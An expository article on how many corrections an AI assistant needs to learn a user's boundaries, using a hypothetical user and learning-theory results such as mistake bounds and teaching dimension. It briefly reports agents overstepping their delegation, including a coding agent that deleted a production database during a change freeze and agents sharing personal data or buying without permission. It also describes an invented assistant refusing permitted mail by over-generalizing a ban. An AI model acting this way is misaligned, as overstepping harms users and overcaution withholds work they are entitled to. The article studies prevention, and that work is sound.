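# How Many Corrections an Assistant Needs to Learn a User's Boundaries

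## What counts as a boundary, a correction and having learned

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model connected to other software, that carries out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions. It orders goods, sends mail, fills in forms and edits files. An agent that works as a person's assistant has to learn what that person does not want it to do. Laws and manufacturers set some limits for everyone. The rest vary by user, and few users could list theirs in advance, so the assistant learns many of them when it oversteps and the user objects.

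Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what learning procedures can and cannot achieve, has counted learners' errors since the 1970s, but most experiments that correct working agents and then test them date from 2025 and 2026. Agents do cross users' boundaries in practice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents into twelve failure modes, including "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what its user understood they had delegated. In one of the cases they cite, from July 2025, a coding agent of the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes.

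### One user and her limits

A hypothetical user, Ruth, has an assistant that shops for her, handles her mail and passes on personal details when a form requires them. At the start, the assistant knows none of her boundaries. No single purchase may cost more than $80. The assistant must not write to her landlord, her former business partner or her brother-in-law. It must never give out her passport number or anything about her health.

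Ruth is invented, but her case is plausible. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models on simulated bookings for users who had a hard budget and two personal details the agent had to ask about before sharing. Some users also had a price above which the agent had to ask. In 22% of episodes, the agent sent one of the personal details without asking, even though the users had stated their rules at the outset.

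A boundary is a rule that sorts the actions open to an assistant into allowed and not allowed for a given user. It can be written as a function *f*(*s*, *a*) that takes a situation *s* and an action *a* and returns one of these values. For Ruth, *f* returns "not allowed" when *a* is a purchase above $80, a message to one of the three people, or a disclosure of the passport number or health details, and "allowed" otherwise. The situation matters because the same act can be right or wrong depending on the request. Booking a hotel is normally fine, but in an example from *HINTBench* (2026) it is wrong because the user asked only for a comparison of three hotels. Boundaries also differ between users. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) imagine a product that sends passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule is too strict for a traveller who books through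 a specialist service and too loose for one who never wants the details shared.

Two values are enough to express "ask me first", which many people prefer, if buying without asking and buying after the user says yes count as different actions, the first forbidden and the second allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Ruth's limits are "never" rules, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

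A boundary is different from a taste, which is a matter of degree, like Ruth's liking for wide shoes and short e-mails. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) treats how well a product fits a shopper and how far an agent may go without asking as two separate functions, and its data support the distinction. Fifteen annotators, each playing a shopper from a given profile, chose the furthest step they would let the agent take without confirmation. Even when the item suited the shopper, the evidence was good, the price was normal and the shop took returns, they withheld permission for automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments.

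A boundary is also different from a fact about the user. The assistant needs to know that Ruth's landlord is called Mr Hale to recognize a message to him, but that fact alone doesn't forbid anything. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a correction and an ordinary fact, since a correction specifies how the agent should behave differently in future.

### What the user sends back

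A correction is feedback that tells the assistant an action it took was wrong. It may include the right action or a reason, but often includes neither. *LiveAsset* (2026) analyzed 331 corrective or clarifying messages to coding agents and found 178 that pointed out a discrepancy in the work, 135 of which stated no requirement. Some corrections don't say explicitly that the action was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts a rephrased request as negative feedback, along with messages that say the assistant was wrong, with or without a remedy.

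A boundary has only two possible labels, and Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that with two labels, "wrong" alone is enough to identify the right one. Not being told the right label becomes a handicap when there are many to choose from. Even with two, "wrong" alone doesn't show which feature of the case made the answer wrong. If Ruth objects to a pair of headphones, the problem could be the price, the shop or headphones in general.

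A question is a request for guidance that the assistant makes before acting, so the user can answer before any damage is done. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses both questions and corrections. It asks when a request is ambiguous and its memory holds nothing relevant, and it takes corrections when it was confident but wrong.

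An approval is a yes to one proposed action and does not necessarily permit the next one like it. Users also do not always consider an approval carefully. In Yan's study, 148 actions outside the assigned task went through under users' own standing rules, and the users had approved 133 of them on the spot.

Edits are harder to classify. Suppose Ruth rewrites the opening of an assistant's draft and sends it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the difference between the two versions is a signal to learn from, and the survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) classifies edits as corrective feedback. That category is slightly too broad for boundaries, because an edit shows which version Ruth preferred but not whether the first was forbidden or just clumsy.

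Silence is even weaker evidence, since Ruth may be content or may not have looked. Neither silence nor thanks for the effort counts as a clear verdict under the scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026).

### Counting on a short log

Here are Ruth's first twelve tasks.

| Task | The assistant | Ruth | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordered printer ink, $30 | silence | no |
| 2 | ordered headphones, $140 | "Too expensive." | yes |
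| 3 | mailed the dentist to move an appointment | "Thanks." | no |
| 4 | mailed the landlord about the boiler | "Never write to him." | yes |
| 5 | asked whether to order a lamp, $95 | "No, that's over my limit." | no |
| 6 | put her passport number in a hotel form | silence (she did not notice) | yes |
| 7 | asked whether a coat at $75 was within her limit | "Yes, buy it." | no |
| 8 | put her passport number in a car-hire form | "Don't give that out." | yes |
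| 9 | drafted a note to a colleague | rewrote the opening | no |
| 10 | ordered groceries, $60 | silence | no |
| 11 | mailed her sister some train times | silence | no |
| 12 | gave a courier her street address | silence | no |

The assistant made four errors, but Ruth sent only three corrections because she missed one. Theorists usually count errors. In the standard setting, used in Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), the two numbers are the same because the learner finds out after every trial whether it was right. The mistake bound is the largest number of errors that any order of cases can force. Users do not check every trial, so a theorem about errors gives a number of corrections only if the user catches every error.

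Ruth's effort can be counted as five messages about limits, the three corrections and two answers. The thanks and the edit are left out because they concerned other things. This count needs to be reported with the errors, since an assistant can avoid nearly all errors by asking about everything. Liu's benchmark includes two hand-written agents that both complete every booking faithfully, but one asks no needless questions and the other asks 2.12 per booking. An error count alone would rate them equal. Liang and colleagues use a coarser measure, the share of tasks that drew any human feedback, which for Ruth's limits is 5 of 12, or 42%.

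The last error came at task 8. Most users would want this figure because it shows how long the errors went on, but it is the least stable of the measures. Littlestone points out that a bound on the number of errors does not determine how early they will come, because one familiar case may repeat any number of times before a new kind turns up. If Ruth had ordered only ink for a year, the last error would have come at around task 300, and there would still have been four errors. A run without errors at the end of a log may also mean only that the remaining limits have not come up. None of the twelve tasks involved the business partner, the brother-in-law or Ruth's health.

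To see what the assistant will do next, researchers have to test it without correcting it. Zhou and colleagues freeze what the agent has learned and then give it new tasks, and Liang and colleagues also test on new scenarios without feedback. Suppose Ruth's assistant gets twenty such tasks. It writes to the former business partner, sends a list of her prescriptions to a travel insurer, and refuses to mail a letting agent because it has read "never write to him" as covering everyone in the property trade. Those three errors give it an error rate of 15%.

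Two of the three are false grants, cases where the assistant treats something as allowed that the user would have refused. If only five of the twenty tasks involved a forbidden action, it got two of those five wrong, or 40%. Zhou and colleagues divide violations by all the test units, including those where no preference applied. Shimizu and colleagues also report the share of unauthorized purchases that a model makes anyway, which ranged from 39% to 87% for sixteen models without a personal policy. Comparing percentages across studies is misleading unless the reader checks which denominator each study uses.

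The log gives four errors, three corrections, five messages, eight tasks and a 15% error rate, and each is a fair answer to "how many?" or "how well?".

### When has the assistant learned the limit?

The answer depends on the assistant's rule class, which is the set of all boundaries it considers possible before it gets any feedback. Suppose it assumes that Ruth has one fixed cap on every purchase, a multiple of $10 from $10 to $200. That class has 20 rules. If the assistant understands her objection to the $140 headphones as a complaint about price, the 13 caps up to $130 remain. The refusal of the $95 lamp leaves nine. Her yes to the $75 coat rules out every cap below $75, leaving only $80 and $90.

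Classes vary widely in size. If any subset of Ruth's 50 contacts might be off limits, there are 2⁵⁰ possible rules, about a million billion. If at most three contacts can be off limits, there are 20,876. An assistant can learn faster with a small class, but the class may not contain the right rule. If Ruth's real cap exempts groceries, an assistant that considers only fixed caps will never learn it, however many corrections she makes. Nobody writes down the class for a language model. The model's training and instructions make some readings of an objection likelier than others, and researchers have to infer the class from the model's behaviour.

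While $80 and $90 are both still possible, the assistant has not learned the cap by the strictest standard, exact identification. In the model that Angluin introduced in the 1980s, a learner can propose a whole rule and either hear that it is correct or receive a case where it fails. Braverman and colleagues let the environment accept a rule that is good enough before it is exactly right. This is closer to real life, because if Ruth never buys anything between $80 and $90, she will never find out that her assistant has the wrong number.

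A second standard requires only a low error rate on new cases. Theorists call this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. After training on cases with the right answers supplied, the learner must do well on new cases from the same source. If one purchase in fifty falls between $80 and $90, an assistant that wrongly settles on a limit of $90 instead of $80 errs on 2% of purchases, which passes any test that allows 5%. The standard doesn't cover cases from a different source, where the learner may do much worse. Shimizu and colleagues could predict the median annotator's held-out purchase decisions with a score of 0.79 after 30 to 40 of that person's own labels. But for the one annotator who labelled all 270 cases, a three-way model trained on clothes and tested on hotels, or the reverse, scored 0.31 to 0.32, compared with 0.83 to 0.91 within one domain.

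The third standard is that the assistant knows which cases it is unsure of. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes this with a learner that may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times but must be right whenever it gives any other answer. The simplest method is to keep a list of the rules that are still possible, answer when they all give the same result, and ask otherwise. Ruth's assistant would buy at $70, decline at $120 and ask at $85, so it would never break her cap even though it doesn't know what the cap is.

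That safety can require many questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example that fits an address book. If exactly one of 1,024 contacts is off limits, an assistant that writes to anybody until the first objection makes one error and then knows the rule exactly. An assistant that may never err has to ask about each new name, up to 1,023 times. Whether avoiding one awkward e-mail justifies a thousand questions depends on who the contact is, which the mathematics doesn't account for.

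### Where a correction is kept

Ruth's objection about her landlord must be kept somewhere to affect next week's mail, and the nearest place is the current conversation. The model works from the conversation's text whenever it writes a reply, so the objection can affect its replies for as long as it remains in that text. A new conversation starts without it, so if every task opened one and nothing else carried over, Ruth might have to repeat herself each time the boiler failed.

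A stored memory outlasts the conversation. In Liang and colleagues' system, it consists of short notes in ordinary language, kept separately for each user. Before acting, the agent looks up the notes most similar to its current task. A new correction updates a closely matching note if there is one and otherwise becomes a new note. Zhou and colleagues store more structured entries, which record the behaviour the user wants, where it applies, and any conditions and exceptions. A memory can also be a permission rule that conventional software enforces from outside the model. If the enforcement works, it blocks actions, such as sending an e-mail, that a model might still take after reading a note against them. Two of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey, IsolateGPT and GAAP, turn a user's decision into such a rule and apply it mechanically to later requests.

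The third place is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its response to any input. Developers can use ratings and edits for further training, and the model doesn't have to look up a correction it has learned this way. But developers update weights only occasionally, and one set of weights usually serves many people, most of whom are unaffected by Ruth's quarrel with her landlord.

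## How the form of a rule sets the number of mistakes

Each correction an assistant keeps shrinks the list of boundaries that are still possible, as Ruth's objection to the headphones did. If the assistant chooses its guesses well, every error can eliminate at least half of the remaining possibilities, which sets an upper limit on the number of errors.

### The halving algorithm

The assistant starts with a list of every rule in its class. For each case, it gives the answer that most of the listed rules give, choosing either answer in a tie. Once it learns the right answer, it deletes every rule that gave the wrong one. Littlestone calls this procedure the halving algorithm, and versions of it go back to 1972.

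The assistant gives the answer that the majority of the rules on its list give, so when it is wrong, at least half of those rules are wrong too, and it removes them. The true rule is never wrong, so it stays. A list of *N* rules can be halved at most log₂ *N* times before only one is left, so the assistant makes at most log₂ *N* errors, however many cases it handles.

Suppose Ruth's $80 cap could have been any whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024. Her first request costs $300. Of the 1,024 caps, 725 allow it, so the assistant buys, Ruth objects, and 299 caps remain. The next item costs $100, which 200 of the 299 allow. The assistant buys it, Ruth objects again, and 99 caps remain. The third item costs $60, which a majority of the remaining caps forbid, 59 to 40, so the assistant declines. Ruth tells it that $60 would have been fine, which leaves 40 caps after three errors.

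Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, no series of purchases can cause more than ten errors. An adversary who picks the prices can cause all ten by always choosing a price that splits the remaining caps evenly and declaring the assistant's answer wrong, which leaves half of those caps possible. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) includes the general result that, for *c* possible caps, the best mistake bound is exactly log₂ *c*, rounded down.

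### What different limits cost

The halving algorithm's ceiling depends only on the size of the class, and for some limits it is far too high.

| Limit | Rules in the class | Ceiling from halving | Best possible mistake bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cap among 1,024 values | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly one banned contact among 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| At most 3 banned contacts among 50 | 20,876 | 14 | 3 |
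| 3 relevant conditions among 100 | 161,700 | 17 | 15 to 17 |
| 200 unrelated yes-or-no settings | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 | 200 |
| A separate cap (1,024 values) in each of 8 contexts | 2⁸⁰ | 80 | 80 |

Writing to everybody until Ruth objects, the one-error method for a single banned contact, also works for several. Each objection identifies one banned contact, so if she bans at most *e* contacts, the assistant makes at most *e* errors, however long her address book is. With a million contacts and at most three bans, the limit from halving would rise to 57 errors, but the assistant would still make at most three with this method.

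The halving algorithm does equally well here. For every rule that bans a given contact, the class contains another that differs only in allowing that contact, so if ties go to "allowed", the algorithm never predicts a ban before Ruth has objected. The ceiling on its mistakes is loose because it assumes each error removes only half of the rules, when an objection to a banned contact usually removes far more.

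The opposite rule, in which Ruth forbids everything except *e* items, also leads to at most *e* errors if the assistant hears the right answer after every case. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the maximum number of errors is no longer the same for the two forms when the assistant gets feedback only after acting.

Rules made of conditions are harder to learn. Suppose Ruth forbids any purchase that renews automatically, comes from a private seller or can't be returned. The assistant can see 100 features of each purchase but doesn't know which three matter. There are 161,700 ways to choose three features from 100, so halving makes at most 17 errors, and Littlestone's lower bound shows that no method can guarantee fewer than 15. Doubling the number of features to 200 raises halving's maximum only from 17 to 20, so irrelevant features add few errors.

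But halving has to check every rule in the class, and *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) notes that it therefore cannot be implemented efficiently when the class is very large. Littlestone's alternative, Winnow, keeps one weight per feature. Each of the 100 features starts with a weight of 1, and the assistant refuses a purchase when the weights of the features present add up to more than 50. After buying something Ruth forbids, the assistant doubles the weights of the features present. After refusing something she allows, it sets those weights to zero. Winnow makes at most 41 mistakes on Ruth's three conditions. This limit is more than twice the one for halving, but Winnow stores 100 weights instead of 161,700 rules.

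Unrelated settings are the worst case, because learning one doesn't help the assistant predict the others. If Ruth has 200 independent preferences about who may see which document, an assistant that guesses each one could be wrong all 200 times. No guessing strategy can guarantee fewer mistakes, since every combination of answers is a possible rule.

The same reasoning covers a limit that changes with the context. Daga and Ramu prove that when a class consists of independent parts, the mistake bounds of the parts add up. If Ruth has a different cap for each of eight kinds of shop, and learning one cap doesn't help with the others, the bound is eight times ten, or 80 mistakes. The bounds for her original limits add up in the same way. A single cap in steps of $10 up to $200 has a bound of four mistakes, three bans among 50 contacts have a bound of three, and twelve kinds of personal detail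 have a bound of twelve if the assistant treats them as unrelated settings. The total is 19, and twelve of those come from the personal details, where the assistant assumed no pattern.

### The Littlestone dimension

A cap and a ban can each belong to a class of 1,024 rules, yet learning the cap takes ten errors and learning the ban takes one. The difference depends on how evenly the cases can split the rules, as a tree can show. A smaller example is a class in which the cap is $20, $40, $60 or $80.

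| First purchase | Ruth's answer | Second purchase | Ruth's answer | Cap that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | allowed | $70 | allowed | $80 |
| $50 | allowed | $70 | not allowed | $60 |
| $50 | not allowed | $30 | allowed | $40 |
| $50 | not allowed | $30 | not allowed | $20 |

Each row is a path through a tree with the $50 purchase at its root. The tree branches on Ruth's first answer, then on her second. It is complete, meaning that all its paths have the same length, and each path fits at least one rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree, which is 2 for these four caps.

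Now suppose exactly one of four contacts is banned. Whichever contact comes first, the answer "not allowed" identifies the banned one, so that branch ends. The "allowed" branch can continue, but the tree is complete only to depth 1, so the dimension is 1. It is also 1 when there are 1,024 contacts and exactly one is banned.

The depth of the tree is a lower bound on errors because an imagined opponent can use the tree to force mistakes. The opponent presents the case at the root, declares the assistant's answer wrong, follows the branch for the opposite answer, and repeats this at each level. In a tree of depth *d* this produces *d* errors, and some rule in the class still agrees with everything the opponent said.

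The dimension *d* is also an upper bound, because Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm never makes more than *d* errors. Like halving, it groups the remaining rules by the answer they give to a new case, but it chooses the answer whose group has the larger dimension, not the one with more rules. The two groups cannot both have dimension *d*, because joining their trees under the new case would make a complete tree of depth *d* + 1, which the definition of *d* excludes. Each error therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one, and after *d* errors the dimension is zero and a single rule is left.

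Halving can make more mistakes than the optimal algorithm. Littlestone constructs a class of nine rules over eight cases in which halving can make three mistakes and the optimal algorithm never makes more than two.

### Limits without a smallest unit

Suppose Ruth's assistant also controls her heating and must not let the house fall below a certain temperature. Between any two temperatures there is another, so an opponent can always pick one that leaves possible limits on both sides. The tree can therefore have any depth, so there is no finite mistake bound. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) cite this kind of threshold in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* as a simple class with infinite Littlestone dimension.

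Rounding the possible values restores a limit on the number of errors, and extra precision raises that limit by only a few. For spending caps up to $1,024, the limit is ten errors in whole dollars and 16 in cents, even though cents allow a hundred times as many values. But rounding can exclude the true rule from those the assistant considers. If Ruth's real minimum is 18.37 degrees and the assistant considers only half degrees, it may go on making errors between 18.37 and 18.5 however often she corrects it.

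Random cases also help, because they seldom land near the limit. Suppose temperatures and the limit are both spread evenly over a range, and the assistant always guesses that the limit is halfway between the coldest setting Ruth has accepted and the warmest she has rejected. The chance of an error on case *n* then averages 1/(2(*n* + 1)). The expected total never stops growing, but it grows too slowly for almost anyone to notice, reaching about three errors over the first thousand cases and fewer than seven over the first million.

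The theory doesn't require cases to be spread evenly. Plaut and colleagues describe a result by Haghtalab and others that lets an opponent choose the distribution each case is drawn from, as long as no distribution concentrates too heavily on a few values. The average number of errors per case, beyond those of the best rule, then goes to zero as cases accumulate for any class of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules of this form have a VC dimension of only 1, because none of them can allow 17 degrees and forbid 19.

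### Does the order of cases matter?

Ruth's purchases aren't chosen to make her assistant fail, so worst-case figures overstate the number of mistakes she should expect. Daga and Ramu measured the difference for rules that accept a band of values, such as wine priced neither too low nor too high. On a scale of 1,023 points, the best possible mistake bound is 18. When they drew the band at random and presented the points in random order, a learner that achieves this bound made 9.0 mistakes on average. A simpler learner, which treats everything as outside the band until it sees a case inside and then searches for the two ends, averaged 6.8, although an opponent can force it to make 19. The simpler learner had the lower average at every size they tested, so a method designed for the worst case can be the wrong choice for an ordinary user.

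An opponent who fixes the order in advance but keeps it hidden can force just as many mistakes from a predictable learner. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settled a 30-year-old question by showing that letting the learner see the cases in advance, without the answers, can cut the bound from *d* to roughly the square root of *d*, but never further. For example, suppose the assistant has a shopping list with only seven different prices. The possible spending caps then fall into eight groups, each allowing a different set of purchases, and the assistant can find the right group with at most three mistakes instead of ten.

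The worst case also depends partly on the opponent having unlimited computing power. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) constructs a class in which such an opponent can force errors on half of all possible cases, while one limited to a program of size *s* can force only about *s* log *s* errors. Limiting the opponent's computing power doesn't lower the worst case for caps, because the opponent only has to find the middle price, which takes almost no computation.

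Prior knowledge may help a real assistant more. Halving counts all rules equally, but an assistant might know that people favour round numbers. Suppose it gives each rule a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and follows the weighted majority. Every error removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the assistant makes at most log₂(1/*p*) errors if the true rule started with weight *p*. If it gave Ruth's $80 cap a weight of one sixteenth, it would make at most four errors. With a cap weighted at one in a million, it could make 19, so weights that reduce errors for most users can increase them for users with unusual limits. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) proves a bound of this form for programs that generate examples of an unknown language.

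### Having to name one rule

The halving algorithm's majority answer need not match any single rule in the class. With one ban among 1,024 contacts, it starts by treating everybody as allowed, which no rule in the class does. An assistant that must always assume one particular contact is banned cannot do this. It might refuse to write to Adams, learn that Adams is allowed, switch to Baker, and continue this way through 1,023 errors. If it picks at random among the remaining names each time, it makes about 6.5 errors on average in the worst case, compared with one for halving.

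*Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (Chase and Mehalel, 2026) shows how large this penalty can become. A learner that must choose one rule from the class at random for each case can keep its expected errors to the order of *d* log *T*, where *T* is the number of cases, and for some classes no such learner can do better. A memory format that can record "one contact is off limits, name unknown" avoids the penalty for bans.

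### Partial feedback

All these bounds assume that the assistant learns the right answer after every case, but Ruth does not check every case. Some weaker feedback is still enough. Kleinberg and colleagues' generator gets no feedback on its own output, only an acceptable example after each attempt, yet it makes at most log₂ *N* errors with *N* candidate languages. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves a similar logarithmic bound for a learner that sees one correct answer per round. Ruth could therefore teach some things by doing them herself, without commenting on the assistant's attempt.

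Feedback on a long task is less informative if it covers only the outcome. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study a learner that must predict the last step in a chain of *M* steps. One unknown function produces each step from the previous ones. The mistake bound can grow with the logarithm of *M*, but no faster, if the learner sees only the correct final step, and it doesn't depend on *M* if the learner sees the whole correct chain. These chains are much simpler than an agent's work on a hotel booking, but the finding is a reason to show an assistant the right steps as well as the right outcome.

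Privacy guarantees can also make corrections weaker. Under differential privacy, no single piece of data may noticeably change what an observer sees, which conflicts with learning a ban from one objection. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (2026) proves that under such a guarantee the number of errors must grow without limit as the number of cases increases, even for a class over three items where one error would otherwise be enough. The growth is slow, a power of the logarithm of the number of cases.

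### When no rule in the class fits

If Ruth's cap exempts groceries and the assistant considers only fixed caps, halving fails because every rule on the list eventually gives a wrong answer and is deleted. The usual remedy is to reduce the weight of a wrong rule instead of deleting it. The number of errors then has no fixed limit, because even the best rule keeps making them. Theorists therefore measure regret, which is the assistant's errors minus those of the best rule on the list.

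Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, determined how small regret can be. If the best rule makes *k* errors and the class has Littlestone dimension *d*, a learner that randomizes its answers can keep its expected errors to *k* plus a term on the order of √(*kd*) + *d*. Suppose the best fixed cap is wrong about 20 of Ruth's purchases in a year, and *d* is 10. The assistant should expect those 20 errors plus about 24 more, multiplied by an unspecified constant factor that applies only to the 24. The same formula applies if some of the 20 are Ruth's own wrong verdicts.

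An opponent can force a learner that does not randomize to make at least 2*k* mistakes, where *k* is the number the best rule makes. If the only rules are "always allow" and "always forbid", and the opponent contradicts every answer, the assistant is wrong every time. One of the two rules is right at least half the time, so the better rule makes at most half as many mistakes as the assistant.

Ruth's assistant would do better with a larger class of rules that allows a separate cap for groceries. It may make ten more errors while learning the second cap, but it should make none after that, whereas the single fixed cap keeps causing about 20 errors a year. A larger class helps in this way when a short description covers the exceptions, as "groceries" does here. If Ruth's exceptions have nothing in common, the assistant has to learn each one separately and can make an error on each.

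## What the assistant learns from questions, corrections and reasons

So far, Ruth has only told her assistant whether each action was right, and she could not choose which cases came up. She could also answer the assistant's questions, choose examples to show it, or explain her objections. Each of these can greatly change the number of corrections it needs.

### Three ways to find a cap

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of locating a threshold to within a thousandth of its range. If Ruth's spending cap is somewhere between $0 and $1,000, that means finding it to within a dollar.

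A passive learner sees purchases at random prices and whether Ruth allowed each one. Her cap must lie between the most expensive purchase she allowed and the cheapest she refused. With *n* purchases, neighbouring prices are on average about 1/*n* of the range apart, so the cap stays uncertain by about that much. Narrowing it to a thousandth of the range takes about 1,000 purchases.

An active learner chooses which prices to ask about. It starts with $500, and when Ruth says no, it tries $250. Each answer rules out half of the remaining range, so ten answers leave 1/1,024 of the original range. If the cap is $80, ten answers narrow it to between $79.10 and $80.08. The learner can also use other users' answers to choose which prices to try first.

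A teacher who already knows the cap needs only two examples, a purchase at $80 that Ruth allows and one at $81 that she refuses. Any cap that fits both is within a dollar of the right one. Learning the cap to the cent would take 17 questions or about 100,000 random purchases, but a teacher would still need only two examples.

The passive learner needs 1,000 verdicts, but if it always guesses the middle of the remaining range, it makes only about three errors on average, by the same calculation as for the heating limit. Ruth would object about three times and confirm the other 997 or so guesses, either aloud or by a silence that the assistant could trust. The active learner makes no errors but interrupts her ten times, so she may prefer the passive learner if a wrong purchase is easy to return.

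### The teaching dimension

The teaching dimension of a rule is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in its class. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest of any rule in it. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) recall in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* that a learner that picks its own questions can never learn faster than one with an ideal teacher. The learner's questions and their answers form a set of examples that singles out the rule, so the teacher could have supplied the same set or a smaller one.

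The teaching dimension can be far below the mistake bound or far above it.

| Limit | Best possible mistake bound | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One cap among 1,024 values | 10 | 2 |
| Exactly one banned contact among 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| At most 3 banned contacts among 50 | 3 | 50 |
| 3 relevant conditions among 100 | 15 to 17 | 1 |
| 200 unrelated yes-or-no settings | 200 | 200 |
| A separate cap (1,024 values) in each of 8 contexts | 80 | 16 |

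If Ruth bans three of her 50 contacts, three examples are enough to teach the rule. If she bans nobody, a teacher has to present all 50 as allowed, since Ruth might have banned anyone left out, but an assistant that writes to everybody until she objects needs no corrections. The teacher has the advantage with the three conditions, because one allowed purchase with all 97 other features would immediately reveal the three forbidden ones, though shops are unlikely to stock such an item.

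If the cap can be any amount, including fractions of a cent, no finite set of examples identifies it exactly, because a slightly higher cap, still below the lowest refused price, would always fit the same examples. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) shows that one example is enough if teacher and learner agree that the learner will always choose the smallest range that fits. Ruth would approve a purchase at exactly $80, and the assistant would take $80 as her cap. But if Ruth didn't know about this rule and approved $60 worth of groceries, the assistant would take $60 as her cap and refuse larger purchases that she wanted.

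### Users as teachers

Ruth's corrections are far from an ideal set of examples, because the cases are determined by the assistant's mistakes rather than by her. Her objection to the $140 headphones showed only that the cap was below $140. If she had objected to an $81 purchase instead, the assistant would have had almost nothing left to learn from further refusals.

People also choose inefficient examples when they are free to pick. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants arranged photographs along a ruler by how easy the objects were to grasp, labelled each one, and then showed the robot as few as they felt necessary. In theory, one photograph from each side of the line between graspable and not graspable would have been enough, but participants used about eight on average. Nobody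 started near the line, and 20 of the 31 started with the object they had rated easiest to grasp. Most said they wanted to begin with clear cases. The robot was not actually learning, so participants had no feedback on when to stop.

Clear cases are a sensible choice if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Suppose Ruth allows an $80 kettle and refuses an $81 lamp. An assistant that knows she is judging by price has found her limit, but one that doesn't may conclude that she dislikes lamps. Khan and colleagues analyse a learner that picks at random among all the thresholds that fit its examples, on both relevant and irrelevant features. If there is one irrelevant feature and the two examples differ on it by a third of its range, their formula gives an error rate on new cases of 50% when the examples are right at the boundary. The rate falls to 31% when they are from opposite extremes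 of the relevant feature.

Negative examples seem to be especially hard to choose. Cakmak and Thomaz had 24 people teach a robot the concept "house", a pink triangle above a square, using paper shapes with six features, three of which mattered. The best strategy takes five examples: two houses that differ in every irrelevant feature, then three non-houses that each change one relevant feature. Only six people taught the rule exactly, and they needed about 11 examples on average. Most of the positive examples were informative, but only about a third of the negative ones were as informative as they could have been. The others often changed several features at once, so the robot couldn't tell which change mattered. An objection to something the assistant did is always a negative example, and it usually also involves several differences at once. The $140 headphones, for example, differed from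 the $30 ink in much more than price.

In a second experiment, asking ten people to use as few examples as possible did not lead them to a better strategy. The experimenters explained the best strategy to another ten people, but only one taught the concept in five examples. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people provide the positive examples and let the robot ask about the rest.

A learner can also tell its teacher what kind of example to provide, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because it knows what the best set of examples looks like without knowing the rule. Ruth's assistant could ask for the most expensive thing she would let it buy without checking and the cheapest thing she wouldn't. Her two answers would replace ten yes-or-no questions, if she knows her own spending cap.

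### How much a reply conveys

Suppose, as before, that Ruth forbids purchases that renew automatically, come from a private seller or can't be returned, and that the assistant has to find these three features among 100. It has just bought her a gym trial that renews.

| Ruth's reply | What the assistant can conclude | Most errors, with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | She forbids at least one feature of the trial | 15 to 17 |
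| "No, get the day pass." | She forbids a feature that the trial has and the day pass lacks | 3 to 17 |
| "No, it renews." | She forbids renewals | 3 |
| "Buy nothing that renews, comes from a private seller or can't go back." | The whole rule | 1 |

The figures assume that Ruth replies the same way every time. If she names the offending feature, the assistant can allow everything she hasn't yet named, and it makes one error for each of the three features. If she gives the right action instead, how much the assistant learns depends on how closely that action resembles the wrong one. The assistant learns as much from a day pass that differs from the trial only in not renewing as it would if she named the feature. If the day pass and the trial have no features in common, it learns no more than it would from "no".

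Users often leave out the more useful part, as most complaints to coding agents in *LiveAsset* did. Training can also discard what users do say. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a written critique they preserve, from training on the full text to reducing it to a single number. If "no" and "no, it renews" receive the same score, a model trained on the scores alone cannot learn the difference. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) avoids this loss by training a model directly on the words.

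### Naming the difference

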